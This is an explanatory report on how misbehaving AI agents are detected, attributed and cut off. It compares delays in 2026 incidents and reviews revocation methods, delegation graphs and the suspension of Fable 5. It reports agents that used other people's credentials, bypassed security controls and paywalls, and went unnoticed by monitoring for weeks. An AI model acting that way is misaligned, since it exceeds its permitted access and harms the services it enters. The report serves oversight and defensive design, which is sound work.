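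By September, nobody needed to cut off the agent. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had established lasting access or seen patient records. But the delay left the portal with a flaw that its managers did not know about and that somebody else could have used.

A credential would have made little difference to the agent's access. According to OpenAI's email, the agent needed no private account or password, so the agency had nothing to revoke. If the agent had signed its web requests, the agency's logs would have linked them to OpenAI from the first day, but someone would still have had to find the requests suspicious. Signatures might have helped after September 10, when officials were trying to separate the agent's requests from everyone else's.

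The case also shows a gap in the designs for agent IDs, which let services reach an agent's deployer but not the reverse. Here the deployer needed to reach a service, and the best address it used was an inbox that staff checked once a day and that, according to the responsible minister, tended to attract hoaxes. A directory of services' emergency contacts would have saved more time than an ID.

### Activity that nobody noticed

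Other cases suggest that slow detection is common. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI confirmed the activity in September. According to The Next Web, it lasted two months on a public website, and OpenAI's monitoring did not uncover it. Anthropic found its own incidents only when it audited 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first incident became public.

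The Next Web slightly overstated the case when it concluded that manual audits and outside researchers had found these breakouts and automated detection never had. The July 19 alert was automatic, although it flagged activity on OpenAI's own systems and came after the agents had left Hugging Face. The September run, which came later, is a clearer exception.

More cases are likely to emerge. Mediafax reported that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about agents that had bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and that OpenAI expected its review to continue for months. Some agents had used exposed passwords, and others had got around paywalls. If the activity dates from the spring, weeks or months passed between access and notification in all of these cases.

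### The delays compared

The table gives the main intervals. Some overlap, so adding them would count some time twice. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Case | Interval | Time | Main stage | Would an agent ID have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, OpenAI | First alert on June 27 to taking the server offline on July 5 | 8 days | Decision | No, responders had found the run |
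| July, Hugging Face | First command on a worker to the agents' last action | 46 hours | Detection | Unlikely, the agents used other people's credentials |
| July, OpenAI | First command on a Hugging Face worker to OpenAI's alert | Almost 8 days | Detection | Only if Hugging Face had seen it and called |
| July, both | Hugging Face's cut-off to the match with OpenAI | Almost 7 days | Attribution | Yes, if the agents had shown it |
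| July, OpenAI | Alert to the first stopped runs | 5 h 34 min | Linking and decision | Possibly, inside OpenAI |
| July, OpenAI | Match to the shutdown of the model family's workloads | 3 days | Propagation | Possibly, as an inventory |
| July, OpenAI | Match to the shutdown of the last known checkpoint | 9 days | Propagation | Possibly, as an inventory |
| September run | Outside access to alert | 15 min | Detection | No |
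| September run | Alert to human review | 3 min | Decision | No |
| September run | Human review to stopped run | About 2.5 h | Decision and propagation | No |
| Medicare | Access to discovery by OpenAI | 54 days | Detection | No |
| Medicare | Discovery to email | 30 days | Decision | No |
| Medicare | Email to first reading | 35.5 h | Propagation | No |
| Medicare | Email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | Propagation | No |
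| German wiki | Activity that OpenAI's monitoring missed | About 2 months | Detection | Unclear |

In July, the longest delay that mattered was OpenAI's detection of the intrusion. Finding the last checkpoint took longer, but it saw little use and the other workloads had already stopped. Attribution took almost as long as detection, and ended within about a day of OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face had spotted the intrusion days before OpenAI did and lacked only the deployer's name, so better attribution could have made up for OpenAI's slow detection. This is the strongest support for agent IDs in the 2026 record, but it assumes the agents would have shown an ID when they had no need to.

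In September, the slowest stage was stopping the run. For the Medicare portal and the German wiki it was detection.

All four cases involve OpenAI's agents, and most of the times come from OpenAI itself. The July record has been checked most thoroughly. Hugging Face published its own account, OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research separately examined the agents' behaviour. The Australian dates after September 10 come from government correspondence. OpenAI is the only source for the September times.

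The cases are also unlikely to be typical. An agent that a monitor catches and stops within a minute may never make the news, so public cases probably overstate the usual delay. But they also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet. In the July, September and Medicare cases, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and operator, so nobody had to find a customer behind the agent or ask a court for records. These times therefore leave out what could be the slowest part of an incident on a commercial service.

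## How does a revocation reach every service that trusts a credential?

A revocation can take effect at a relying service in four ways: the credential expires, the service asks the issuer about it, the service downloads a list of withdrawn credentials, or someone sends the service a notice. The worst-case delay ranges from about a second to the credential's whole lifetime, depending on the method. It can be longer for sub-agents and for work that an agent queued before the revocation.

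In the formulas below, L is the lifetime of a token, P is the time between two checks for updates (the polling interval), C is how long a service or an intermediary reuses a cached answer, and d is the time a message takes to cross the network. The formulas measure time from when the issuer records the revocation, so they exclude the time spent on detection, attribution and decision.

### Letting the token expire

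In the simplest arrangement, the issuer stops renewing the agent's token and waits for it to expire. The hotel platform checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it keeps accepting the token until then. The worst-case delay is the token's full lifetime, L, which occurs when the issuer renewed the token just before recording the revocation. The average delay is about half that.

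Okta, which sells login and access management to companies, has a "kill switch" for AI agents. According to its support page, as of June 2026 an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server by hand to use it. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, so Okta advises customers who need a quick response to set up their own monitoring alerts.

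Okta claims in a product announcement that it can "instantly revoke all access tokens" of a misbehaving agent. This can be true, but revoking tokens is a separate step from disabling the agent, and an administrator who had read only the announcement might skip it. Some access could survive even after the tokens are revoked because, according to Okta's *Universal Logout revocations*, each connected app manages the cookies and tokens it issues.

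Definitions of a short token lifetime vary. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft standard for security notices, allows a "short-lived" token to last up to 60 minutes. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that uses much shorter lifetimes. The prototype is a broker that stands between a company's agents and its cloud systems, so the agents never hold credentials for the systems they change. The broker checks each request and obtains a token for that one action. The token lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the minimum there.

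Shorter token lifetimes mean more renewals. A million agents need about 280 renewals a second with one-hour tokens and almost 17,000 with one-minute tokens. He and Yu's broker reached 240 requests a second on Amazon's cloud before Amazon began to refuse them. Agents with shorter-lived tokens also lose access sooner during an issuer outage. Expiry is good for privacy, since the issuer sees when an agent renews but not which services it visits.

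### Asking the issuer on each use

OAuth also offers introspection, in which the service sends the token to the issuer to check whether it is still active. If the service checks on every request, the delay is only d. Operators of most busy services would rather reuse a result for up to C, which raises the worst-case delay to C + d. Caching matters less for an agent that keeps moving to new services, because a service must check with the issuer when it first sees a token.

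He and Yu found that a similar check, confirming that a certificate was current, took a median of 0.03 milliseconds with a cached answer and 2.40 milliseconds when the broker queried the revocation service. Both medians are over 5,000 trials on one private network. The check would take longer for a service elsewhere on the internet, though probably not long enough for an agent's user to notice.

The larger drawback is dependence on the issuer. The issuer must answer a query for every uncached request at every service, so a runaway agent that floods a hotel with requests would flood the issuer too. If the issuer goes offline, every service that relies on it is affected at once.

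Introspection is also the worst of the four mechanisms for privacy, because the issuer learns which services an agent uses and when. If the assistant company issues the credential for Claire Duval's agent, it learns little that it doesn't already know, since the agent runs on its servers. A separate body that issued credentials for many deployers would build up a record of this activity for all their customers.

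### Downloading a list of withdrawn credentials

With a status list, the issuer publishes a file with one bit per credential, and each credential carries its position in the file. The service downloads the file every P seconds and looks up the agent's bit. If the service downloads directly from the issuer, the worst-case delay is P + d. If an intermediary keeps copies of the file for up to C, the service may download an old copy, so the worst case is P + C + d.

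The clearest measurement of polling delay comes from He and Yu's broker. Three copies ran in one Amazon region and polled a central revocation service every five seconds. After the service recorded a change, the brokers took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to refuse all affected requests. These times fit the formula, in which the worst case is one polling interval plus a little network time and the average is about half that.

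One organisation controlled every broker in the test, so the test shows how long polling takes but not how many independent services would poll. The brokers polled a single counter, and raising it voided every certificate issued before then, not just one agent's. A list that revokes agents individually would be larger but should take about as long to spread.

The 5.2-second figure also excludes tokens the broker had already obtained. The broker checks for revocation before it requests a token, so a token issued just before the cut-off remains valid for its full 60 or 900 seconds. In the worst case, a token leaked on Amazon's cloud would stay usable for about 15 minutes. To reduce the damage, He and Yu limit each token to particular actions and resources.

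A status list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. If 10,000 services download it every five minutes, the issuer sends about 4 megabytes a second, regardless of how many agents those services see. If the services polled every five seconds instead, they would send 2,000 requests a second, and He and Yu warn about this load in large deployments.

Downloading the whole file gives more privacy than introspection because the issuer cannot tell which agent a service is checking. But a service that has seen an agent once can keep looking up that agent's bit and learn of a revocation months later.

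### Sending a notice

The issuer can instead notify services as soon as it revokes a credential. Under the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard for this, a service (the receiver) opens a stream with a transmitter, such as the company that handles its logins, and the transmitter sends it security events. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page, the two parties can also add or remove the subjects that a stream covers. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework as final in September 2025, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the events.

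*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is intended for "human or robotic users". A session-revoked event contains the transmitter's name, the intended receiver and the subject, which can be a session, a user, a device or a combination. It can also include the reason for the revocation and its time, from which the receiver can work out how late the notice is. Another event reports that a credential was created, changed, revoked or deleted. A third changes the permissions in a token, which could serve as a quarantine. In one sample, the subject's role changes to "ro-admin", apparently a read-only administrator.

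CAEP isn't specific to AI agents, but its formats could fit them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require support for subjects named by an issuer and an identifier, so the assistant company could name itself as the issuer and `assistant-4.2:7f3a91` as the identifier. The transmitter must sign every event, so an outsider can't easily forge a revocation.

If the notice arrives, the delay is d. If it gets lost, the service keeps accepting the token until it expires, so the worst case is L again unless the service also polls a list. The draft profile allows events to be delivered by push or poll, and the default is polling if the receiver does not name a method. A service that accepts this default learns of a revocation only when it next polls, up to P + d later. A service can also comply with the draft without handling revocations at all, because an implementation needs to support only one of three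 uses, and one of those is reporting whether a device meets security rules.

Notices need little traffic, only one message per receiver for each revocation. It is harder to ensure that every receiver has set up a stream in advance. Without one, a company may hear about a problem late, as Cloudflare did in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach. According to Okta, Cloudflare learned of the compromise three days after Drift had revoked the stolen credentials. Notices could also inform the train operator of trouble with an agent it has never served, because the draft profile requires receivers to assume that a stream covers all subjects.

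*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) describes how a security tool or an outside login provider could ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make her log in again. The request reaches the server in time d, but services that check tokens without contacting the server would accept them for up to L after that. Revoking all of a user's tokens is also a coarse measure for agents, since it would log out Duval as well as her agent. The draft is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, and it expired in August 2026.

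The table shows the delays for invented but plausible values, with one-hour tokens, five-minute polling, a one-minute cache and one second for a message.

| How the service finds out | Worst-case delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token expires | L | 60 min |
| Service asks the issuer every time | d | 1 s |
| Service asks and caches the answer | C + d | 1 min 1 s |
| Service polls a status list through an intermediary | P + C + d | 6 min 1 s |
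| Notice arrives by push | d | 1 s |
| Notice gets lost, no other check | L | 60 min |
| Notice gets lost, status list as backup | P + C + d | 6 min 1 s |
| Global Token Revocation, services check tokens offline | d + L | 60 min 1 s |

In the earlier example of 1,000 faulty agents, the three minutes that the notice took to spread led to 300 contacts. Waiting for one-hour tokens to expire could allow 6,000. A push with a status list as backup looks like the best compromise for most services, because the push is fast and, if it fails, the status list takes minutes rather than an hour.

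### When the service cannot check

When a service cannot reach the issuer or download a fresh list, it either accepts the credential anyway (failing open) or refuses it (failing closed).

If a service fails open when it loses its connection to the source of revocations, legitimate agents can keep working, but so can a revoked agent until the connection returns or its token expires. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to cut that connection. If the service fails closed, a revoked agent can keep working only until the cached answer expires, but any outage longer than that stops every agent.

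He and Yu designed their broker to fail closed. When they simulated a lost connection to the revocation service, the broker refused all 1,000 test requests once its five-second cache had expired. But this means a one-minute outage would block every agent's changes for about 55 seconds. They acknowledge that the broker is a single point of failure, and they leave a separate emergency route for human staff.

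A service with a one-hour cache can keep working through a one-hour outage, but it may accept a revoked credential for up to an hour. A sensible service would decide whether to accept an unconfirmed credential based on what the agent is trying to do. The hotel platform could let agents with unconfirmed credentials read their bookings but refuse new purchases until it can check again.

### When an agent has passed its authority on

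Agents often delegate some of their authority to sub-agents. A sub-agent can receive authority from more than one agent, so revoking one grant does not always mean the sub-agent should stop. Suppose Duval's main agent uses a flight agent and a hotel agent. Both may instruct the same payment agent, which uses a receipt agent.

```
          Duval's main agent (root)
               /             \
              v               v
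     A: flight agent    B: hotel agent
               \             /
                v           v
              C: payment agent
                      |
                      v
              D: receipt agent
```

The assistant company now withdraws the flight agent's permission to use the payment agent, the arrow from A to C. A simple cascade revokes C and everything below it, so the hotel agent can no longer pay for rooms even though nobody objected to that. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. They treat each grant as an edge in a graph, and an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from the root. In their notation, revoking edge e in graph G cuts off

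reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where reach(G) is the set of agents that the root can reach, and the backslash means "without". In other words, the rule cuts off the agents that the root could reach before the revocation but not after it. Without the arrow from A to C, the root still reaches all four agents, through B in the case of C and D, so nobody is cut off. A has merely lost the right to use C.

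| Grant withdrawn | VERA cuts off | A simple cascade cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | Nobody | C and D |
| Root → A | A | A, C and D |
| C → D | D | D |
| A → C and B → C together | C and D | C and D |

In the last row, software has to remove both grants before it works out which agents still have authority. If it checks each revocation separately against the original graph, neither A → C nor B → C appears to cut off any agent, so C and D keep running without authority.

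A cascade can also cut off too few agents. If D belonged to another deployer, a cascade limited to the first deployer's systems would revoke C but not D. Under VERA, services can find D by checking signed records of the grants, without contacting a central server.

Liu and colleagues replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority, and in 8, deployers shared an agent. VERA kept all 320 shared agents that a cascade would have revoked even though they had another valid source of authority. The researchers chose the workflows themselves, so the counts do not show how common sharing is in commercial systems.

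VERA's rule assumes that one source of authority is enough. If the payment agent needed approval from both the flight agent and the hotel agent, withdrawing either grant should stop it. The rule is also unsuitable if the payment agent itself has malfunctioned, because the company should then revoke every grant to it. VERA does not deliver revocations, so a service can apply the rule only to those it has received, and the delays in the table still apply.

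### Work already in the queue

Suppose the flight agent tells the payment agent to buy 40 seats at midnight, and the company then withdraws the flight agent's permission at 9 p.m. The payment agent is still running properly on the hotel agent's authority and the order is still in its queue, so it pays for the seats at midnight.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) analyses how an agent's authority can survive revocation in queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations, credentials derived from the first one, and operations that another company has already prepared. A service may check the token only when it accepts a job. A purchase can therefore still go through after an administrator has cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen the agent's program exit.

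Zhu and Wang's solution starts by closing the original authority, so that nobody can issue new credentials or grants under it. Each service then puts up what they call a fence at the point where an action becomes final, which for the airline is when it charges the card. After that, the airline refuses any charge that depends on the closed authority, even if it accepted the order earlier. Shared agents may continue only if they explicitly switch each job to another valid authority, so the payment agent can't complete the flight agent's order just because it also works for the hotel agent.

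Messages travelling between services need to be tracked separately. One service may report an empty queue just before it sends a message, and another may do so just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but the work has not stopped. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message sent with a record that the receiving service accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. The authority is quiescent if it can no longer cause any protected action, and not quiescent if someone has found work still live. If evidence is missing, the verdict is indeterminate, and waiting longer does not make it quiescent. A service that has no fence and cannot be queried about its queue therefore prevents a quiescent verdict.

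In Zhu and Wang's tests, cancelling the task alone did not stop late actions, and neither did closing the authority without putting up a fence. Closing the authority and putting up a fence did stop them, including after a restart. The 17 test cases involved no outside service, so they support the logic of the design but do not show that airlines or cloud companies could run it. The design also cannot undo earlier actions, so if the airline charged the card before the fence went up, somebody has to ask for a refund.

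### Confirming that the agent has stopped

An issuer may believe that a revocation is complete when it is not. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, a paper that shares two authors with *VERA*, split the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The transmitter queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
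5. Every gateway (a server that checks agents' requests before passing them on) starts refusing the agent and sends back a receipt.
6. No further action by the agent takes effect during a set period.

In their main experiment, the researchers broke the link between the fourth and fifth stages. Two receivers were each responsible for four gateways. A login server sent both receivers a signed session-revoked notice, and both acknowledged and stored it. A firewall rule then stopped one receiver from passing the notice to its gateways. Of 225 requests made after the revocation, 112 still took effect, although the login server's records showed a successful delivery. When the researchers removed the firewall rule, the gateways refused all 225.

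The result was identical in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines, because the layout determined which requests would get through. The experiment shows that the issuer cannot use the first four stages to tell a complete revocation from a failed one, since the records from those stages look the same in both cases. The 112 requests do not measure how often such failures happen.

Liu and colleagues also tested revocation with a live agent that could react to what happened. After a revocation that worked, the agent made 31 more requests across 17 runs, and the gateways refused them all. After a broken revocation, it made 344 requests across 18 runs, and 145 of them changed files or database records. It is encouraging that the agent mostly gave up quickly when refused, but the test covered only one model on ten tasks, which it rarely completed even when nothing was blocked.

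A second delivery route can repair some of these failures. One simulation of 1,000 gateways blocked the notices to a fifth of them. Gateways that only polled a log of revocations let through about 51 forbidden requests each on average. With pushed notices and a separate repair route, they let through fewer than one each. When half the notices were blocked, the repair route still kept forbidden requests below two per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the researchers' preset limit of 8.1. Polling the log needed six.

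Receipts work only if the issuer knows which gateways should send them. A company may have that list for its own gateways, although OpenAI took nine days in July to find the last checkpoint on its own machines. An issuer whose credentials work across the web may have no such list. If the issuer doesn't know a service exists, the only limit it can rely on there is the token's expiry date, and only if the service checks it.

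## How can all agents of one kind be cut off at once?

Services can cut off every agent of one kind if the agents' credentials show what kind they are. The order then contains a rule, such as "refuse every agent that runs model X in scaffold Y below release Z". A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Cutting off agents by a shared attribute is called population-level revocation. It makes sense when the fault is in something the agents share, because every copy will probably fail in the same way. Unlike a list of identifiers, a rule also covers sessions that users have not started yet.

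### A rule over attributes

Suppose the assistant company behind Claire Duval's agent uses a model called Lumen 3 and a scaffold called TripKit (both invented). Inside TripKit releases before 2.6, Lumen 3 books a room again whenever the hotel is slow to confirm. Refusing every identifier that begins with `assistant-4.2` would stop all of the company's agents of that version, but not those that other companies have built from the same two parts. The hotel platform needs this rule:

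```
refuse if   model = Lumen 3
     and    scaffold = TripKit
     and    scaffold release < 2.6
```

| Agent | What its credential shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duval's agent | Lumen 3, TripKit 2.4 | Refuse |
| The same agent after an update | Lumen 3, TripKit 2.6 | Serve |
| A rival company's agent | Lumen 3, the rival's own scaffold | Serve |
| An agent on a fine-tuned copy of Lumen 3 | Voyage 1, TripKit 2.4 | Serve, though it may share the fault |
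| An agent that switches between models | TripKit 2.4, no model given | The rule gives no answer |

The rule works only if the credential identifies the model, the scaffold and the release, the hotel has reason to trust those entries, and the hotel's software can evaluate the rule. Few credentials contain any of this information today. When an entry is missing, the hotel must either refuse the agent, which may turn away many that work properly, or serve it, which lets anyone escape the rule by leaving the entry blank.

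If a single issuer granted all the credentials, it can search its records and revoke every credential that matches the rule, and services need only run their ordinary revocation check. With many issuers, each would have to run the same search, or services would have to apply the rule to every credential they see.

Rules can be broader or narrower than this one. Chan and colleagues list attributes that apply to one instance, one user, all instances whose instructions contain something harmful, one dated version of GPT-4, or all versions of GPT-4.

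A rule such as "below release 2.6" also works only if credentials contain version numbers that software can put in order. Some credentials would instead contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file. A hash identifies one exact build but does not show whether it is older than another, so somebody would have to publish a list that matches hashes to releases. A service could then refuse builds listed as faulty, but a single edit to a faulty build would produce a new hash that is not on the list. Or it could accept only builds listed as repaired, but that would shut out everyone who runs a harmless variant.

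### Who vouches for the model and the scaffold

An agent's claim about its model and scaffold is not proof, and a deployer's signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true. The assistant company knows which scaffold it runs because the scaffold is on its own servers. It knows the model only from what the developer's API returns, so when it signs "Lumen 3", it is repeating what the developer reported.

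*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that includes the provider, model and version, and a hash of every tool the agent can use. Before granting access, a gateway recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools, compares it with the one in the certificate, and checks for revocation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent certified to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its hash no longer matches, so the gateway refuses it access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools. The basic version of the check takes about 97 microseconds. For closed-source tools, however, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could change the code without changing the hash.

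Such a certificate also cannot show that somebody has replaced the model with a fine-tuned one. Zhou suggests two ways to detect this. One is attestation, which is signed evidence, often rooted in hardware, of what software is running. The other is replay, in which a verifier reruns the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the outputs.

Replay gives a probability rather than proof. Suppose a substituted model would fail any single check with probability ε. It then passes n independent checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If that probability is at least α, then

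ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α set at 5 percent, ten clean checks rule out only substitutes that would fail more than about 26 percent of checks. A hundred clean checks lower that figure to about 3 percent. The verifier also needs to know how much the genuine model's outputs vary from run to run. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in repeatability. When a model is less repeatable, the verifier has to allow more tolerance, which makes it easier for a similar model to pass.

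Attestation covers only the machine that produced it. Duval's agent depends on at least two machines, the assistant company's server for the scaffold and the developer's server for the model. The hotel would need evidence from both, and some way to tell that they worked on the same request. Zhou argues that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks verification for every agent after it. The tests used real model calls in chains of 5 to 20 agents, but that is still far from competing companies having to trust each other's evidence.

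### When the label does not match the model

Even a credential issued in good faith can misidentify the model. Many customers buy access from a cloud platform or another reseller instead of the developer. Chan and colleagues note that the original deployer would then have to work with the reseller to get an ID to the end user. A reseller can also sell a model under a different product name, which a rule about Lumen 3 would not match.

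Model routers also make this harder. A router chooses a model for each request, perhaps a cheap one for easy questions and an expensive one for hard ones. A credential issued at the start of a session can therefore list the models the router might use, but not which one will handle each request. If one of those models turns out to be faulty, services have to refuse every agent behind the router or none of them. A user can also build a system that combines the outputs of two companies' models, and neither company could detect it.

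An agent can switch models within a single product. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 block a request, the request goes to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies the user, but an airline dealing with the agent would see only "Fable 5" in the agent's credential.

A fine-tuned copy has a new system identifier, which Chan and colleagues propose linking to the original system's. A rule for the original could then also apply to the copy. This works when the deployer does the fine-tuning and so knows about it, but someone who downloads a model's weights and trains them further independently can leave out the link. Fine-tuning may also have removed the original's fault or made it worse.

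These weaknesses matter less in an accident, because a company whose agents malfunction usually wants them stopped and has little reason to lie about the version. Its records are more likely to be the problem. In July, OpenAI needed nine days to find the last known checkpoint of one model family on its own machines. Attestation and replay become necessary mainly when the operator or someone else is trying to keep the agents running.

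### The Drift revocation

In August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked a whole class of credentials at once. Salesloft owns Drift, a chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Customers could connect Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep records of their own customers, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then reached Drift's cloud environment, took customers' tokens, and used them to copy data out of Salesforce from August 8 to August 18. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, put the number of affected organisations in the hundreds, while Okta counts more than 700.

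Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token of the Drift application on August 20. They could do this without knowing which tokens the thief had, because Salesforce had issued all of them to the same registered application and could select them by that one attribute and refuse them itself. This is about as easy as population-level revocation gets, because Salesforce both issued the tokens and ran the service that accepted them.

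Even so, the revocation came 12 days after the first theft and two days after the last recorded one. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.

It was also too narrow. Salesloft told customers on August 20 that those who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But the attacker also had tokens for Drift Email, which connects to mailboxes, and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on August 28 and revoked those tokens. Elastic, a software company, found its Salesforce data untouched but one of its mailboxes exposed.

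Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the secret keys Drift used to identify itself, but it could not do this for the API keys. Each of these customers had to cancel its API keys at the services that had issued them.

Cutting Drift off meant finding every credential it held, but no single issuer could search for them all because each saw only the credentials it had granted. The other issuers needed a warning, but the early notice, on August 20, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Workday, which makes business software, learned of the problem on August 23, the same day as Cloudflare, and then invalidated Drift's tokens itself.

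A week later, on August 28, Salesforce disabled its connection with Drift and, later that day, with all other Salesloft products, according to Martin in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. The wider cutoff went beyond the evidence, because Salesloft had found no sign of malicious activity in the other products. Salesforce eventually restored those connections. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

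This incident involved a thief with stolen tokens, but the same method would work on malfunctioning agents. If a faulty assistant held OAuth tokens at the hotel platform, the platform could revoke every token issued to that assistant. It could not revoke only the sessions running an old scaffold release, because an ordinary token identifies the application but not its version.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

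On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The government used export-control powers after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

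Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the order to 5:21 p.m. Eastern on June 12. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

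Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:58 p.m. and the first error a minute later, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order to suspend access arrived. This measures one user's access through the API, and it isn't clear how much of the time was spent reading the order and deciding what to do.

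Resellers had to act as well. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a blog post that quotes Vercel's changelog. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check for less obvious routes, such as model aliases, fallback settings and vendors that might keep sending requests to a suspended model. The firm also noted that foreign employees might use the models indirectly, through a company's internal tools or autonomous agents.

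Those indirect routes made nationality hard to check. One customer account may serve thousands of employees, or another company's customers. Even if Anthropic had checked the passport of everyone who signed up, it would not have known who was instructing an agent through several intermediaries. Blocking everyone was probably also the safest course legally, because serving a single foreign national by mistake would have violated the order. This explanation comes from Anthropic, which publicly opposed the order, but nothing in its published terms suggests that it had a faster or narrower method ready.

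Access returned in stages. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1, 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to switch it back on.

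The June 26 step was narrower because it used an attribute that Anthropic could check: whether a customer was on a list of approved organisations. The nationality of everyone who uses a customer's account is harder to check.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests), which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. That suggests a rule that addresses the government's worry more directly, which is to refuse Fable 5 when it runs without the new classifier. But the model is called Fable 5 with or without the classifier, so an outside service could apply this rule only if credentials also contained the version of the safeguards.

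### How narrow a cut-off can be

A cut-off can be no narrower than the attributes that somebody can check. Let T be the set of agents that an order is meant to stop. The checkable attributes sort all agents into groups, and a service cannot tell the members of one group apart. It has to treat them alike. The smallest cut-off that catches every agent in T is therefore

⋃ { g : g ∩ T ≠ ∅ }

This is the union of all groups g that contain at least one target. On June 12, any of Anthropic's customer accounts might have been used by a foreign national, so every group contained a possible target and the union included every customer.

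Suppose 100,000 agents run Lumen 3, 10,000 of those use TripKit, and 2,000 of those use a TripKit release earlier than 2.6.

| What services can check | Agents refused | Refused without having the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| Model and scaffold | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Model, scaffold and release | 2,000 | 0 |

An order can be narrower than this if its author accepts that it will miss some targets. If 95 percent of the faulty agents belong to one deployer, refusing only that deployer's agents might be sensible. Anthropic did not have that option because the directive covered every foreign national.

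The drawback of adding attributes is that each one makes an agent easier to recognise. An agent with a rare model and scaffold and an unusual set of tools may be the only one of its kind, and services could follow it from site to site without any identifier.

### Security keys and aircraft

The makers of security keys have faced this choice for years. A security key is a small device that proves a user's identity when she logs in, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, writes the standards. When a user registers a key with a website, the device sends a new public key and a number that identifies its model, according to the Alliance's *The Truth About Attestation*. It can also sign the message with an attestation key that the manufacturer built in. The website then looks up that model's entry and verifies the signature, as the Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Statement* (2025) describes.

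The alliance distributes the entries through its Metadata Service, which also reports problems with a model. StrongKey's *Metadata Service*, the documentation for one company's login server, lists the possible statuses, including REVOKED, ATTESTATION_KEY_COMPROMISE and UPDATE_AVAILABLE. A website can set its own response to each status, so this is a working example of relying services evaluating a rule over attributes.

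The group size balances privacy against the damage from a leaked key. If every device had its own attestation key, websites could use it to track the owner, but if a manufacturer put the same key in ten million devices, one leak would cast doubt on all of them. Ackermann made this argument in a 2019 discussion of the web login standard, citing FIDO's policy of one attestation key per 100,000 devices, which hides the individual owner and limits the effect of a leak to one batch. Lundberg (2019) replied that even this overstates the damage, because login keys created before the leak remain safe and only later registrations become doubtful.

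StrongKey's server checks a device model's status when someone registers a device. A website that does only this will keep accepting devices that were registered before the problem was discovered. Agent credentials would need to be checked at each use, or expire quickly enough that agents must soon apply for new ones. Firmware updates leave another gap, because a status report can identify a repaired version, but the website may not be able to tell which version a user's device has.

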